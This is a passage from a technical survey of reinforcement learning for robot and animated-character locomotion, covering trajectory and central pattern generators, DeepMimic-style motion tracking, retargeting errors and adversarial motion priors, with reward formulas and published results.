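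Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that this conflict grows with the size of the robot. Early in training, random target angles make a light robot stutter rapidly. The stutter soon becomes rapid footsteps, from which the robot learns to stand and walk. Vibration can thus help the robot learn to walk, but the policy may stay at rapid stepping if the reward doesn't distinguish it from walking.

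A heavier robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up. If every length grows by a factor c, mass grows by c³. The required stiffness is proportional to mass times length, so it grows by c⁴, but motor torque grows only by about c³. In a robot twice as large, the same random error in a target angle uses twice the share of the available torque, and exploration soon hits the motor's limit. Lower gains would make learning easier, but the policy would transfer poorly.

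Morgenstein and colleagues avoid the conflict by training twice. They first trained a simulated Apollo humanoid with low gains and no joint friction, delay or limits on torque or speed. At the same time, they trained a second network to predict the robot's next pose. They then used these predictions as a reference motion for a new policy in an accurate simulation with high gains, and that policy ran on the real robot. The paper doesn't compare the method with ordinary training, so how much it helps is unclear.

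### Motor limits and restricted ranges

The strength of the simulated motors implicitly constrains the gait. A character with very strong joints can use movements impossible for a person, but one with weak joints may never learn to stand. Constant torque limits are also a poor model of muscles. *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (2019) replaced them with limits learned from a muscle model and got more humanlike movement without tuning the limits for each task. *AMP* cautions that more realistic actuators can still produce unnatural behavior.

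Designers can also begin with strong motors and weaken them. *Learning to Get Up* (2022) does this for characters getting up from the floor. Each time the policy's worst test score passes a threshold, the torque limits shrink by a fixed factor. Training stops when a stage takes too long, which suggests that the character has become too weak for the task. The weakened character moves more slowly and uses less energy than the strong one would, even though the reward has no energy penalty. *SATA* (2025) does the opposite for a quadruped's torque policy, gradually raising the torque limits and the control rate.

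The range of joint movement can follow a similar schedule. Long and colleagues began training their stair-climbing humanoid with its arms and waist fixed, then gradually widened their range of movement. The robot had to learn to walk with its legs first, so it couldn't come to rely on flailing its arms. Once the range is wide, however, only the reward and the robot's learned habits discourage flailing.

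### Trajectory generators

A *trajectory generator* is a formula that produces a repeating leg movement. Tan, Zhang and colleagues gave their quadruped a fixed trotting rhythm, and the policy could only make small corrections. Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, let the policy change the rhythm as well. Their controller for the Minitaur, a quadruped with eight motors, works as follows at each time step:

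1. The policy receives four readings of the body's tilt and rotation, the commanded speed, and the current point in the stride, which it gets as a sine and a cosine.
2. It chooses a stride frequency, a stride length and a walking height.
3. The generator advances a shared clock by an amount proportional to the frequency.
4. Each leg reads the clock with its own fixed offset. For bounding, the front and back legs are half a cycle apart.
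5. A cosine wave swings each leg back and forth, and a sine wave lifts the foot during the swing.
6. The policy adds a correction to each of the eight motor targets, and PD controllers follow the sum.

The generator fixes the order of the legs, the share of the stride each foot spends in the air and the basic shape of the movement. Without corrections from the policy, a generator set for walking could never bound, and no leg could step out of turn to stop a fall. Corrections make these movements possible, but large ones can also bring back bad gaits.

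Because the generator supplies much of the movement, a simple policy is enough. Iscen and colleagues used a linear policy with 77 parameters, one for each pair of the 7 inputs and 11 outputs. It learned in fewer than 1,000 trials from a reward that measured only speed. Policies trained with the same algorithms but without a generator could not follow changes in the commanded speed. On the real robot, all the slow-walking policies worked, and the gaits resembled those in simulation.

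The bounding generator had less influence. It failed immediately on its own, and different learning algorithms and settings turned it into different gaits. The most stable policies largely overrode it and moved the robot forward in jumps. A generator makes its own rhythm the easiest to find, but the policy may abandon that rhythm unless the designer limits the corrections.

### Central pattern generators

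A *central pattern generator* (CPG) is a circuit in an animal's spinal cord that produces rhythmic movement. Engineers imitate it with oscillators, usually one for each leg or joint. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2022), in *CPG-RL*, gave each leg of a Unitree A1 an oscillator with three changing quantities:

- The amplitude r sets the length of the step. The policy chooses a goal for it between 1 and 2, and r moves smoothly toward that goal.
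- The phase θ is the leg's position in its stride. The policy chooses how fast it advances, from 0 to 4.5 cycles a second.
- The direction φ sets which way the foot moves, so the robot can walk sideways and turn.

For a step straight ahead, the foot's target position relative to the hip is

forward position = −d × (r − 1) × cos θ

height = −h + g × sin θ

where d is the maximum step length and h is the height of the body. When sin θ is positive, the foot is in the air and g is the clearance, which the user can set from 3 to 12 centimeters. When it is negative, g is a smaller number that presses the foot into the ground. The controller then works out the joint angles that put the foot there.

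This makes a rapid shuffle hard to produce. A foot can't complete more than 4.5 strides a second, and its target rises to the full clearance in each one. The policy acts 100 times a second, but it can't make the foot vibrate much by changing the step length either. In Bellegarda and Ijspeert's equation for r, which sets the step length, a change takes about 50 milliseconds to be 90 percent complete. If the policy reversed its goal for r at every decision, only about 5 percent of the change would reach the foot.

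Bellegarda and Ijspeert compared this with a policy that outputs target angles, using the same reward for speed, stability and low energy use. The returns were similar, but the target-angle policies had unnatural gaits that exploited the simulator. When the robot had to move in all directions, these policies made it take tiny steps with its front legs and hold both back legs in the air. Further training made the gaits stranger without raising the return. Policies that also worked in a second simulator sometimes appeared after fewer than 50 training rounds, but when they appeared varied from run to run. A longer hand-written reward gave more natural gaits, but the robot matched the target speed less accurately.

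Besides having a different action space, the CPG policies received the state of the oscillators, which works as a clock. The researchers also judged naturalness by eye. Even so, such different gaits earned similar returns, which shows that the reward did little to separate them and that the gait depended mostly on the structure of the controller.

The legs in this version have no direct connection, so the policy is free to learn any footfall order, and it settled on an approximate trot. Designers can also *couple* the oscillators. Each leg's phase then speeds up or slows down according to

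strength × sin(other leg's phase − own phase − desired difference)

which pulls the two legs toward the desired difference. Stronger coupling makes the footfall order more reliable and harder to change. In Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert (2022), in *Visual CPG-RL*, coupling improved energy efficiency, speed tracking and tolerance of sensor delays.

Building a rhythm into the action space rules out some movements. In *CPG-RL*, a leg can pause in the air, but it can't retrace its path or lift its foot above the set clearance. Mittal and colleagues note that CPGs push a policy toward symmetrical, wave-like motion, while climbing a tall box requires asymmetric movements that don't repeat. A newer design, *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), learns the shape of the wave instead of fixing it by hand. This allows more varied strides but keeps the basic motion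 periodic.

### Codes for learned movements

A *latent skill space* takes the structure of movement from recordings, so it isn't limited to one rhythm. A low-level network first learns from motion clips how to turn latent codes into joint commands. The designer then usually freezes this network and trains a high-level policy to do the task by choosing codes. Random exploration over the codes tends to produce fragments of recorded movement instead of a stutter.

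The high-level policy can still output codes unlike any the decoder was trained on. Suppose a code is a list of 32 numbers, and each one follows a standard normal distribution while the decoder trains. The length of the code (the square root of the sum of its squares) then almost always falls between 3.5 and 8. If the high-level policy can set each number anywhere from −3 to 3, it can output a code of length 17. Each number is plausible alone, but the combination is far from anything in the decoder's training, so the decoder could produce any movement. If that movement earns more task reward, training reinforces it.

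Even with ordinary codes, a policy that switches between a code for walking and one for turning at every step may produce a jerky motion that appears in no recording. An earlier remedy penalizes codes unlike those from the decoder's training, but Peng and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem because it checks the codes and not the motion they produce. Their method scores the motion directly with an adversarial style reward.

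Peng and colleagues also compared the two approaches. The policy with a latent skill space learned new tasks faster, but only after 300 million samples of pretraining, which their method doesn't need. At 50 decisions per second, that would be about 69 days of simulated movement. This pretraining is easier to justify if many tasks share one decoder.

Bronars and colleagues note that humanoid robots increasingly use a related two-level design. A low-level policy trained to track whole-body motion replaces the PD controller, and a high-level policy selects the movement to track. Unlike the stiffness of a PD controller, which the designer can set, the stiffness of a tracking policy depends on its training. How this affects the way the high-level policy learns is still an open question.

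## Tracking a recorded motion

The low-level tracking policies in these two-level designs learn to copy a recording frame by frame. Most of them build on *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), a method developed for animated characters. *DeepMimic* trained a separate policy for each clip of roughly 0.5 to 5 seconds. The character receives a reward 30 times a second based on how closely its body matches the recorded pose for that moment.

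### The DeepMimic reward

When the character also has a task, such as hitting a target, the total reward is

reward = 0.7 × imitation reward + 0.3 × task reward

The imitation reward is a weighted sum of four terms. Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks toward 0 as the error grows.

| Term | Weight | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.65 | exp(−2 × Σ error²) | Rotation of each joint, in radians |
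| Velocity | 0.10 | exp(−0.1 × Σ error²) | Angular velocity of each joint, in radians per second |
| End effectors | 0.15 | exp(−40 × Σ error²) | Positions of the hands and feet, in meters |
| Center of mass | 0.10 | exp(−10 × error²) | Position of the center of mass, in meters |

If all twelve of the humanoid's joints are off by 0.1 radians, the pose term falls to 0.79. If one foot is 10 centimeters out of place, the end-effector term falls to 0.67. The large factor of 40 makes this term sensitive to small errors at the hip, knee and ankle that add up at the foot. But the exponentials are almost flat far from the recording. The end-effector term is practically zero whether a foot is 60 or 50 centimeters out of place, so it gives little guidance when the body is badly misplaced.

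The policy also receives a *phase variable*, a number that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, then resets if the motion repeats. It indicates which recorded pose comes next. The recording contains no forces, so the policy must still learn which PD targets produce the movement.

### Where episodes start and end

If every episode starts at the first frame, the policy has to learn the motion in order. This is a problem for a backflip, because a character that can't yet land earns less by jumping than by staying on its feet. *Reference state initialization* instead starts each episode at a random frame of the clip. The character sometimes begins upside down in midair, so it can practice the landing and receive reward for midair poses before it has learned to jump.

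*Early termination* ends the episode when a part such as the torso or head touches the ground. The character receives no reward for the remaining time, which penalizes falling. Ending the episode also keeps the training data from filling up with samples of the character struggling on the floor.

Peng and colleagues removed each device in turn. The table gives the final scores, where 1 is the maximum.

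| Skill | Both devices | No reference state initialization | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Spinkick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

Without early termination, characters could fall over and imitate the motion while lying on the ground. Removing reference state initialization lowered the backflip policy's score by only 0.06, but the policy never flipped. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, which presumably matched the recording well enough before takeoff and after landing. Walking needed neither technique. Most of the numbers come from a single training run, though the team saw consistent behavior across repeated runs.

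### Why tracking excludes most bad gaits

The vibrating quadruped scored slightly higher than the walking one under a speed reward. A tracking reward clearly separates such gaits. Suppose a humanoid shuffles forward at exactly the recorded speed on nearly straight legs. At some moment in the stride, each hip is 0.3 radians from the recording, each knee 0.5 radians and each foot 25 centimeters. The pose term is then 0.26 and the end-effector term is below 0.01. Even with the maximum velocity and center-of-mass terms, the total reward is at most 0.37, while the trained walking policy averages 0.985.

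The reward is less effective against a fine tremor on top of a correct pose, because the tremor barely changes the joint angles. The velocity term does respond to it but contributes at most 0.1 to the reward. Trackers for real robots therefore usually keep a penalty on changes in action.

The weights also limit how much the task can change the motion. A policy that abandons the clip completely loses up to 0.7 per step and can gain at most 0.3. Smaller departures can still increase the total reward, and Peng and colleagues found that tasks need them. The table shows how often the humanoid hit a randomly placed target.

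| Task | Imitation and task reward | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a target with a spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Hit a target with a thrown ball | 75% | 5% | 93% |

With the task reward alone, the character ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it, and this succeeded more often than throwing. Tracking the recorded throw prevented this strategy and lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points. For the kick, however, tracking the recording raised the success rate, probably because the recording contained a movement that random exploration would rarely find.

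### When the clip doesn't fit the task

Tracking a recorded motion requires choosing a suitable clip. When Peng and colleagues trained a simulated Atlas robot to climb stairs using a recording of walking on flat ground, it succeeded but moved awkwardly, and they suspected that the clip was the cause. Using several clips helps if they are similar. In one variant, the policy earns the imitation reward for whichever clip it currently matches best. With five clips of walking and turning, the character turned when its target direction changed, then resumed walking forward. With very different clips, such as a frontflip and a sideflip, the policy could learn only some of them.

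Timing is also rigid. The phase variable advances at a fixed rate, so the recording keeps playing even if the character stumbles. A longer jump needs more time in the air than the recorded one, but the clip allows no extra time.

*Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes both constraints. Its method, AdaMimic, starts from one clip and keeps a few key moments, such as takeoff and landing. The designer edits some of these, for example by moving the landing point forward. The reward depends on the robot's position in the world only at the key moments, but the joint angles must still follow the original clip throughout. A second stage of training adds a network that speeds up the phase variable or slows it to as little as a quarter of its normal rate.

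On the hardest variations in simulation, AdaMimic's average position error at the key moments was 10 centimeters. A DeepMimic-style policy that kept tracking the original clip had an error of 48 centimeters but succeeded more often, in 81 percent of episodes against AdaMimic's 74. An episode failed only if the average error at a key moment exceeded 1 meter, so a policy could succeed without making the requested change. The tests on a real G1 are more convincing. AdaMimic learned jumps of 30 and 40 centimeters from a clip of a 20-centimeter jump and succeeded in five of six trials. A policy that tracked a clip edited by geometric rules, with every frame fixed in advance, failed all six. The designer still has to pick the key moments and specify how to edit them, which is much easier for a jump than for a dance.

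### Trackers for large motion collections

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong et al., 2025) adapted tracking to long recordings on a real G1. Its reward gives equal weight to errors in the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. The reward aligns the recorded pose with the robot's location and heading before comparing poses, so a robot that has drifted sideways can still earn reward for moving correctly. Only three penalties remain, on joint limits, changes in action and self-collision. An episode ends when the torso, a hand or a foot strays too far from the recording, which catches failures earlier than waiting for a fall.

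A recording of several minutes mixes easy and hard passages, and starting training episodes at random points spends too much practice on the easy ones. Liao and colleagues divide the recording into one-second segments and start more episodes shortly before the places where the policy tends to fail. This let policies complete three long recordings after 8,000 to 10,000 training iterations. Policies trained without it were still failing after 30,000 iterations, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing passage.

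The same settings worked for all 25 recordings the team selected from LAFAN1, each about three minutes long. The policies completed all of them in a second simulator that wasn't used in training. On the real robot, the team demonstrated shorter excerpts, including two cartwheels in a row and jumps with a full turn. The paper gives no overall success rate or tracking error for the hardware.

BeyondMimic trains a new policy for each recording. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy on 700 hours of motion capture, using 128 GPUs for a week. They counted a motion as failed if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot differed from the recording by more than 25 centimeters. They retrained BeyondMimic to follow many motions with one policy and also tested another tracker, Any2Track.

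| Test motions | SONIC | BeyondMimic, retrained | Any2Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of motion absent from SONIC's training | 98.5% | 82.0% | 61.6% |
| New recordings of familiar kinds | 99.2% | 85.4% | 69.4% |
| PHUMA, a separate dataset | 97.2% | 73.8% | 78.5% |

SONIC's average error in the position of body parts relative to the pelvis was 24 millimeters, against 41 for BeyondMimic. The other two trackers were trained only on LAFAN1, which is more than a hundred times smaller than SONIC's training set, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of more data. Network size seems to matter less. In a separate test, enlarging SONIC's network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters raised its success rate on new kinds of motion from 98.0 to 99.6 percent.

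On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions, with an average error of 26 millimeters compared with 22 in simulation. The error increased most at the feet, from 29 millimeters in simulation to 54 on the robot. Errors there matter most for locomotion because foot placement determines whether the robot slips or trips.

A general tracker can still follow a motion less accurately than a policy trained only for that motion. *MimicX* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the released version of SONIC on twelve motions with policies trained for each motion by BeyondMimic's method. Each approach completed 60 of 72 runs, and neither could reliably perform a broad jump. On a forward jog, both had world-position errors of about 5 centimeters. On a heel-and-toe dance, SONIC's error was 22 centimeters, compared with 7 for the specialized policies. Part of that gap is drift, because SONIC isn't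 trained to hold its position in the room, and its own success measure ignores horizontal drift.

MimicX finds the moments where a policy fails, then changes the reward weights and starting points to train the policy on them. MimicX and a simpler method that trained with two settings chosen in advance each completed 66 of 72 runs, but MimicX tracked the jump and the dance more accurately. Liu and colleagues report that a higher tracking reward doesn't guarantee a longer run. In a kung fu sequence, one change raised the reward from 0.57 to 0.63, but the robot failed earlier, at step 677 instead of 879.

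How much data a general tracker needs is less clear than SONIC's results suggest. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a general policy trained on about 3.5 hours of motion, after its developers removed duplicates, infeasible movements and clips with inconsistent foot contacts. They argue that poor clips interfere with training. Such systems differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which choice explains a difference in their results. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, therefore changed one element at a time in a single G1 tracker. Some choices clearly affected tracking, while others mainly changed the motors' effort or the complexity of training.

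### Generating the reference as the robot moves

A tracker needs a reference motion, but a robot crossing unfamiliar ground has no recording of the right movement. One solution is to generate the reference as the robot walks. SONIC has a planner that turns a commanded speed, direction and style into a short stretch of motion for the tracker to follow. In simulation at commanded speeds of up to 5 m/s, the planner and tracker together kept the robot upright in 197 of 200 runs, compared with 86 for a controller built specifically for locomotion.

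Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, also take the terrain into account. Their system works as follows:

1. The team collects about five minutes of people walking, climbing stairs, vaulting a hurdle and getting on and off a box. They expand this to about an hour by changing the obstacles' heights and adjusting the motion to fit.
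2. A *diffusion model*, a network that produces data by removing noise step by step, learns to predict the next half second of motion. Its inputs are the previous two frames, the target direction and a map of ground heights.
3. A tracker learns to follow the motions in the dataset.
4. The tracker then trains further on references from the diffusion model, over more varied terrain and with an added reward for heading toward the goal.

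To test whether generating the reference helps, Zhang and colleagues gave the same tracker either a generated reference or a fixed one. The table shows how often the simulated robot reached its goal with each.

| Obstacle | Height in the fixed reference | Height in the test | Fixed reference | Generated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 50 cm | 50 cm | 99.8% | 100% |
| Box | 50 cm | 70 cm | 60.6% | 96.6% |
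| Box | 50 cm | 80 cm | 23.0% | 96.2% |
| Hurdle | 35 cm | 55 cm | 34.8% | 92.0% |
| Stairs | 20 cm | 25 cm | 11.4% | 98.6% |

The tracker can adapt a fixed motion slightly because it also receives terrain observations. With the reference for a 50-centimeter box, it succeeded on a 60-centimeter box 98 percent of the time, but it failed on stairs only 5 centimeters higher than the recorded ones. The tracker's final training, which used references from the diffusion model, covered the full range of test heights, so these results may overstate the advantage on obstacles outside that range.

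The final training also allowed the tracker to deviate somewhat from the generated motion. When the robot approaches a box from a position where it can't climb, the tracker sometimes makes it walk around the box instead.

A tracker trained on clean recordings has had no training on the sliding feet or sudden jumps that generated motion can contain. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the tracker on the generator's output. *UniAct* (2025), which turns text, music or a path into motion, instead restricts the generator to combining entries from a fixed vocabulary of short movements learned from robot motion data. The paper reports a 19 percent improvement in success when tracking low-quality references.

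### How retargeting errors affect a tracker

A tracking reward trains the policy to reproduce retargeting errors, such as sunken, floating or sliding feet. If the reference foot floats 5 centimeters above the ground when it should bear weight, the policy cannot both match the reference and stand on that foot.

The errors can come from the source as well as from the conversion. In *PHUMA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied Humanoid-X, a 231-hour dataset made largely from internet videos. Software that recovers motion from video often misjudges the person's height above the ground. Some clips also show people sitting on chairs that don't exist in the robot's simulation.

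The team estimated the ground level in each sequence by a majority vote over foot heights, then cut the motion into four-second clips. They discarded clips with too much jitter, too little foot contact or a center of mass far outside the feet's area of support. Only about a quarter of the data remained, but success on test motions rose from 50.6 to 87.0 percent. These tests count a tracking error above 15 centimeters as a failure, while the more usual threshold is 50 centimeters. Each of the four filters alone raised success to between 80.6 and 83.0 percent. The filters evidently overlap, and removing the worst clips by almost any sensible rule produces most of the gain.

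Lee and colleagues then compared retargeting methods on cleaner motion-capture data from the AMASS collection. Standard inverse kinematics and Araújo and colleagues' General Motion Retargeting (GMR) scale the human positions to the robot's size. SINK first reshapes a model of the human body to match the robot. PhySINK, the team's own version of SINK, adds penalties for exceeding the joint limits and for feet that are off the ground plane or slide during contact. The table's first four columns give the share of frames in the curated motions that meet each criterion, and the last gives the success rate of policies trained on the AMASS data.

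| Method | Matches the human pose | Not floating | Not below ground | Not sliding | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse kinematics | 27.6% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| GMR | 56.3% | 14.7% | 100% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
| SINK | 94.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 76.2% |
| PhySINK | 94.8% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 79.5% |

The criteria for foot height allow an error of only 1 centimeter. From SINK to PhySINK, ground penetration almost disappeared and sliding fell by three quarters, but the success rate rose by only 3.3 percentage points. It rose more when the match to the human pose improved. Trackers apparently tolerate shallow, persistent contact errors fairly well. The test motions also came from PhySINK, which gives it an advantage, but Lee and colleagues report that it kept its lead when they prepared the test motions with GMR.

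GMR's row also shows how correcting one error can cause another. GMR's last step shifts the whole clip vertically until its lowest point touches the floor, so if a foot dips 5 centimeters too low in a single frame, the rest of the clip floats by 5 centimeters. Deshmukh and colleagues instead found ground penetration in most frames of GMR's output, so the two teams may have handled this step differently.

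The finished PHUMA dataset combines the filtered clips with other recordings, for a total of 73 hours. Policies trained on it succeeded on 92.7 percent of its held-out motions, compared with 76.2 percent for policies trained on 21 hours of AMASS and 46.1 percent for those trained on 2.4 hours of LAFAN1. This test again favors PHUMA, since the held-out motions come from the same collection. On 504 newly filmed videos, policies trained on PHUMA succeeded 82.9 percent of the time and those trained on LAFAN1 28.4 percent, so clean data isn't enough if it covers too few kinds of movement. On a real G1, the average position error was 34 millimeters with PHUMA training and 41 millimeters with AMASS training.

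Errors that look rare in a dataset can still ruin a particular motion. Araújo and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of four retargeted versions of 21 motions. For 14 of the motions, every version worked almost perfectly. Apart from the dances that PHC had sunk into the floor, the clearest failures had two causes. In a stop-and-go run retargeted with ProtoMotions, the robot's legs passed through each other, and the policy finished 26 percent of trials in a simulation that mimicked the real robot's software. In one dance retargeted with GMR, the waist angle jumped suddenly during a ten-second passage, and the policy finished 51 percent. Policies trained on Unitree's own versions of these two motions finished every trial.

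Some failures depended on where the reference started, not on the quality of the motion. A policy for one turning motion succeeded in 14 percent of runs when the reference began at its first frame and in 100 percent when it began 49 frames later. The robot starts from a standard standing pose and may not be able to reach the first recorded pose safely.

Newer retargeting methods try to prevent contact errors during the conversion. *OmniRetarget* (2025) preserves the body's contacts with the ground and with objects, and reports that policies trained on better-retargeted motions succeed more often. *ReActor* (2026) points out that this approach relies on foot contacts estimated from the recording. *ReActor* instead retargets inside a physics simulation while training a tracking policy, so the simulated contacts keep the robot's legs from passing through each other.

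Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea to prepare their training data. They train a first policy to track the retargeted motion, record what the simulated robot does, and use that recording as the reference for the final system. The new reference is physically possible in the simulator, but it also includes any deviations from the retargeted motion that the first policy introduced.

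## Adversarial motion priors

A tracking reward compares the robot with one recorded pose at each moment, so someone has to choose the clip and set its tempo. *Adversarial motion priors* (AMP), which Peng and colleagues introduced for animated characters in 2021, make these choices unnecessary. AMP's style reward measures how closely a brief movement resembles the recordings as a whole, so the policy can draw on any part of them at any time. The reward comes from a discriminator, a neural network trained alongside the policy to tell recorded motion from the policy's motion.

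### Imitation through a discriminator

AMP builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became known for producing realistic images. In a GAN, a generator network produces images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. As the images improve, the discriminator relies on finer differences, which the generator then learns to remove. Ideally, training ends when the generated images are so similar to real ones that the discriminator does no better than chance.

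*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) replaces the generator with a policy. The discriminator D takes a state and an action and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that they came from the demonstrations. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, but a policy's actions first pass through a physics simulator, which usually provides no gradient. GAIL therefore turns the discriminator's output into a reward:

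reward = −log(1 − D(s, a))

The policy receives a reward of 0.11 for a step with D = 0.1 and 0.69 for a step with D = 0.5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then maximizes the total.

Motion capture records how a dog's legs moved but not the actions that moved them, so GAIL in this form can't use it. Peng and colleagues instead give the discriminator a *state transition*, the states at two consecutive time steps. Unlike a single pose, a transition shows the direction of movement. Someone walking backward passes through much the same poses as someone walking forward, but in reverse order.

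Earlier adversarial methods often trained unstably and produced worse motion than tracking. Much of Peng and colleagues' contribution was a set of design choices that made the approach work.

### Features, loss and style reward

The discriminator receives only selected features of each state, measured relative to the character's pelvis and the direction it faces:

- the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis
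- the rotation of each joint
- the velocity of each joint
- the positions of the hands and feet

None of these features describes the task or the character's place in the world, so designers can use the same ones for any task. Without velocity features, a character that was supposed to imitate a roll settled into holding a fixed pose on the ground, even though two successive poses already imply the joint velocities. Velocities at both ends of a transition should also help expose vibration, because they show when a joint reverses direction within one time step.

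The discriminator's output can be any number. Training pushes it toward 1 for recorded transitions and toward −1 for the policy's, by minimizing

average over the data of (D − 1)² + average over the policy's motion of (D + 1)²

This *least-squares loss* comes from image generation. Mao, Li and colleagues (2016) explain in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* that the usual loss flattens out once the discriminator is confident, leaving the generator little to learn from. They also connect the least-squares loss to the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

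AMP converts the output into a reward between 0 and 1:

style reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²]

A transition with D = 1 receives a reward of 1, and one with D = −1 or lower receives 0. Between these values, the reward rises fastest near D = −1, where the motion looks least like the data. Raising D from −1 to −0.8 adds 0.19 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.01.

### The reward under an ideal discriminator

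We can work out what this reward measures by assuming that the discriminator has learned perfectly. Let p be the density of a particular transition in the policy's motion and q its density in the data, meaning roughly how often each contains it. That transition contributes

q × (D − 1)² + p × (D + 1)²

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives q(D − 1) + p(D + 1) = 0, so the best output is

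D = (q − p) / (q + p)

which agrees with the more general formula that Mao and colleagues derive. It follows that D − 1 = −2p/(p + q), and substituting this into the style reward gives

style reward = 1 − (p / (p + q))²

| Frequency in the policy's motion | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Far less often than in the data | near 1 | near 1 |
| Half as often as in the data | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| As often as in the data | 0 | 0.75 |
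| Twice as often as in the data | −0.33 | 0.56 |
| Ten times as often as in the data | −0.82 | 0.17 |
| Absent from the data | −1 | 0 |

The reward for a movement therefore depends on both how natural it is and how often the policy already makes it. A policy that matches the data exactly earns 0.75 at every step, and no policy can average more. A policy can earn more on some transitions by making them less often than they occur in the data, but it must then make others more often, and it loses more on those than it gains because the reward rises ever more slowly with q/p. A policy that reproduces only half of the data makes each of those transitions twice as often as they occur in the data, and earns 0.56. In theory this discourages a policy from dropping parts of the data, but in practice AMP policies still do.

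A perfect discriminator would be useless with a small dataset. At 30 frames per second, 4.5 seconds of motion contains about 135 transitions. A simulated robot will never reproduce any of them exactly, and retargeting errors can make some physically impossible for it. A perfect discriminator could therefore give −1 to everything the robot does, making the style reward zero everywhere. AMP works because a real network's output changes gradually, so movements close to the recorded ones receive some reward.

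### Stabilizing the training

To keep the discriminator's output from changing too sharply, Peng and colleagues add a *gradient penalty* to its loss:

(10/2) × average over the data of |∇D|²

Here ∇D is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the input features. If a recorded knee angle is 40 degrees and the output is still rising at that point, the policy can raise its score by bending the knee to 50 degrees, past anything in the data. The discriminator then learns to reject the new angle, the policy swings back, and training can oscillate indefinitely. A flat output at the recorded transitions removes the incentive to overshoot.

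The gradient penalty is large compared with the rest of the loss. A discriminator that always outputs 0 has a loss of 2, and perfect separation would reduce this to 0. But a slope of 0.5 at the recorded transitions adds 1.25, so the penalty for a sharp boundary close to the data offsets much of the reduction from separation.

Peng and colleagues trained characters to imitate single clips with and without the penalty, and found it to be the most important component. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training, the finished motion had visible flaws, and many skills took much more training to learn.

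A *replay buffer* further stabilizes training. It stores 100,000 samples of motion from recent training rounds, and the discriminator trains on this mixture instead of only the latest batch. If it trained only on the newest motion, it could lose the ability to recognize an earlier bad gait, and the policy could return to that gait. In the derivation above, p therefore describes a blend of recent policies.

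A full round of training has these steps:

1. The character starts from a random recorded frame and, on most tasks, the episode ends early after a fall, as in *DeepMimic*.
2. The policy acts, and the simulator produces a series of transitions.
3. Each transition earns a task reward and a style reward. Their weighted sum is the total reward, with both weights at 0.5 when the character has a task.
4. The transitions go into the replay buffer.
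5. The discriminator trains on equal batches from the recordings and the buffer.
6. PPO updates the policy using the total reward.

Training took 100 to 300 million samples, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

### Comparison with tracking on single clips

Peng and colleagues compared AMP with *DeepMimic*'s tracking method by having characters imitate one clip at a time with no other task. They aligned each character's motion with its clip by dynamic time warping, then measured the average distance between the character's joints and those in the clip, with positions taken relative to the pelvis. The table gives some of these errors in meters.

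| Motion | Tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Jog | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Run | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Jump | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Spin | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| Sideflip | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Frontflip | 0.278 | 0.425 |
| Dog trot | 0.019 | 0.026 |

Tracking had the lower error on 18 of the 20 motions tested, all but the humanoid's spin and sideflip. An average error of 3 centimeters in a walk is hard to see, and Peng and colleagues describe the results as comparable in quality. But the alignment probably favors AMP, because it removes timing errors and AMP has nothing that keeps the character in time with the clip.

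AMP's worst failure also came from not synchronizing the character with the recorded motion. On the frontflip, the character learned to shuffle forward without falling instead of flipping. Some trackers end an episode when the character strays from the recorded pose, but AMP can't because it has no current reference pose to compare with.

Tracking is best suited to single clips. AMP's advantage appears with larger collections, because it doesn't need a planner to choose among clips. A humanoid trained on 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running from eight people walked at target speeds of about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, although the clips weren't labeled by gait or speed. With separate clips of walking and punching, it learned to walk up to a target and hit it, a combination that no clip showed. The range of the data still matters, since a character trained only on walking clips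 couldn't reach the faster speeds.

### Three rewards on a quadruped

In 2022, Escontrela and colleagues applied AMP, previously used in animation, to a real robot, the Unitree A1. They used 4.5 seconds of data from a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. They retargeted the clips to the robot and computed velocities from the differences between frames. During training, the commanded forward speed varied from −1 to 2 m/s, and the policy also received commands to move sideways and turn. The style reward had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35.

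They compared this policy with one trained on the task reward alone and another trained on the task reward plus the 13 hand-written style terms described earlier. The table gives the results in simulation.

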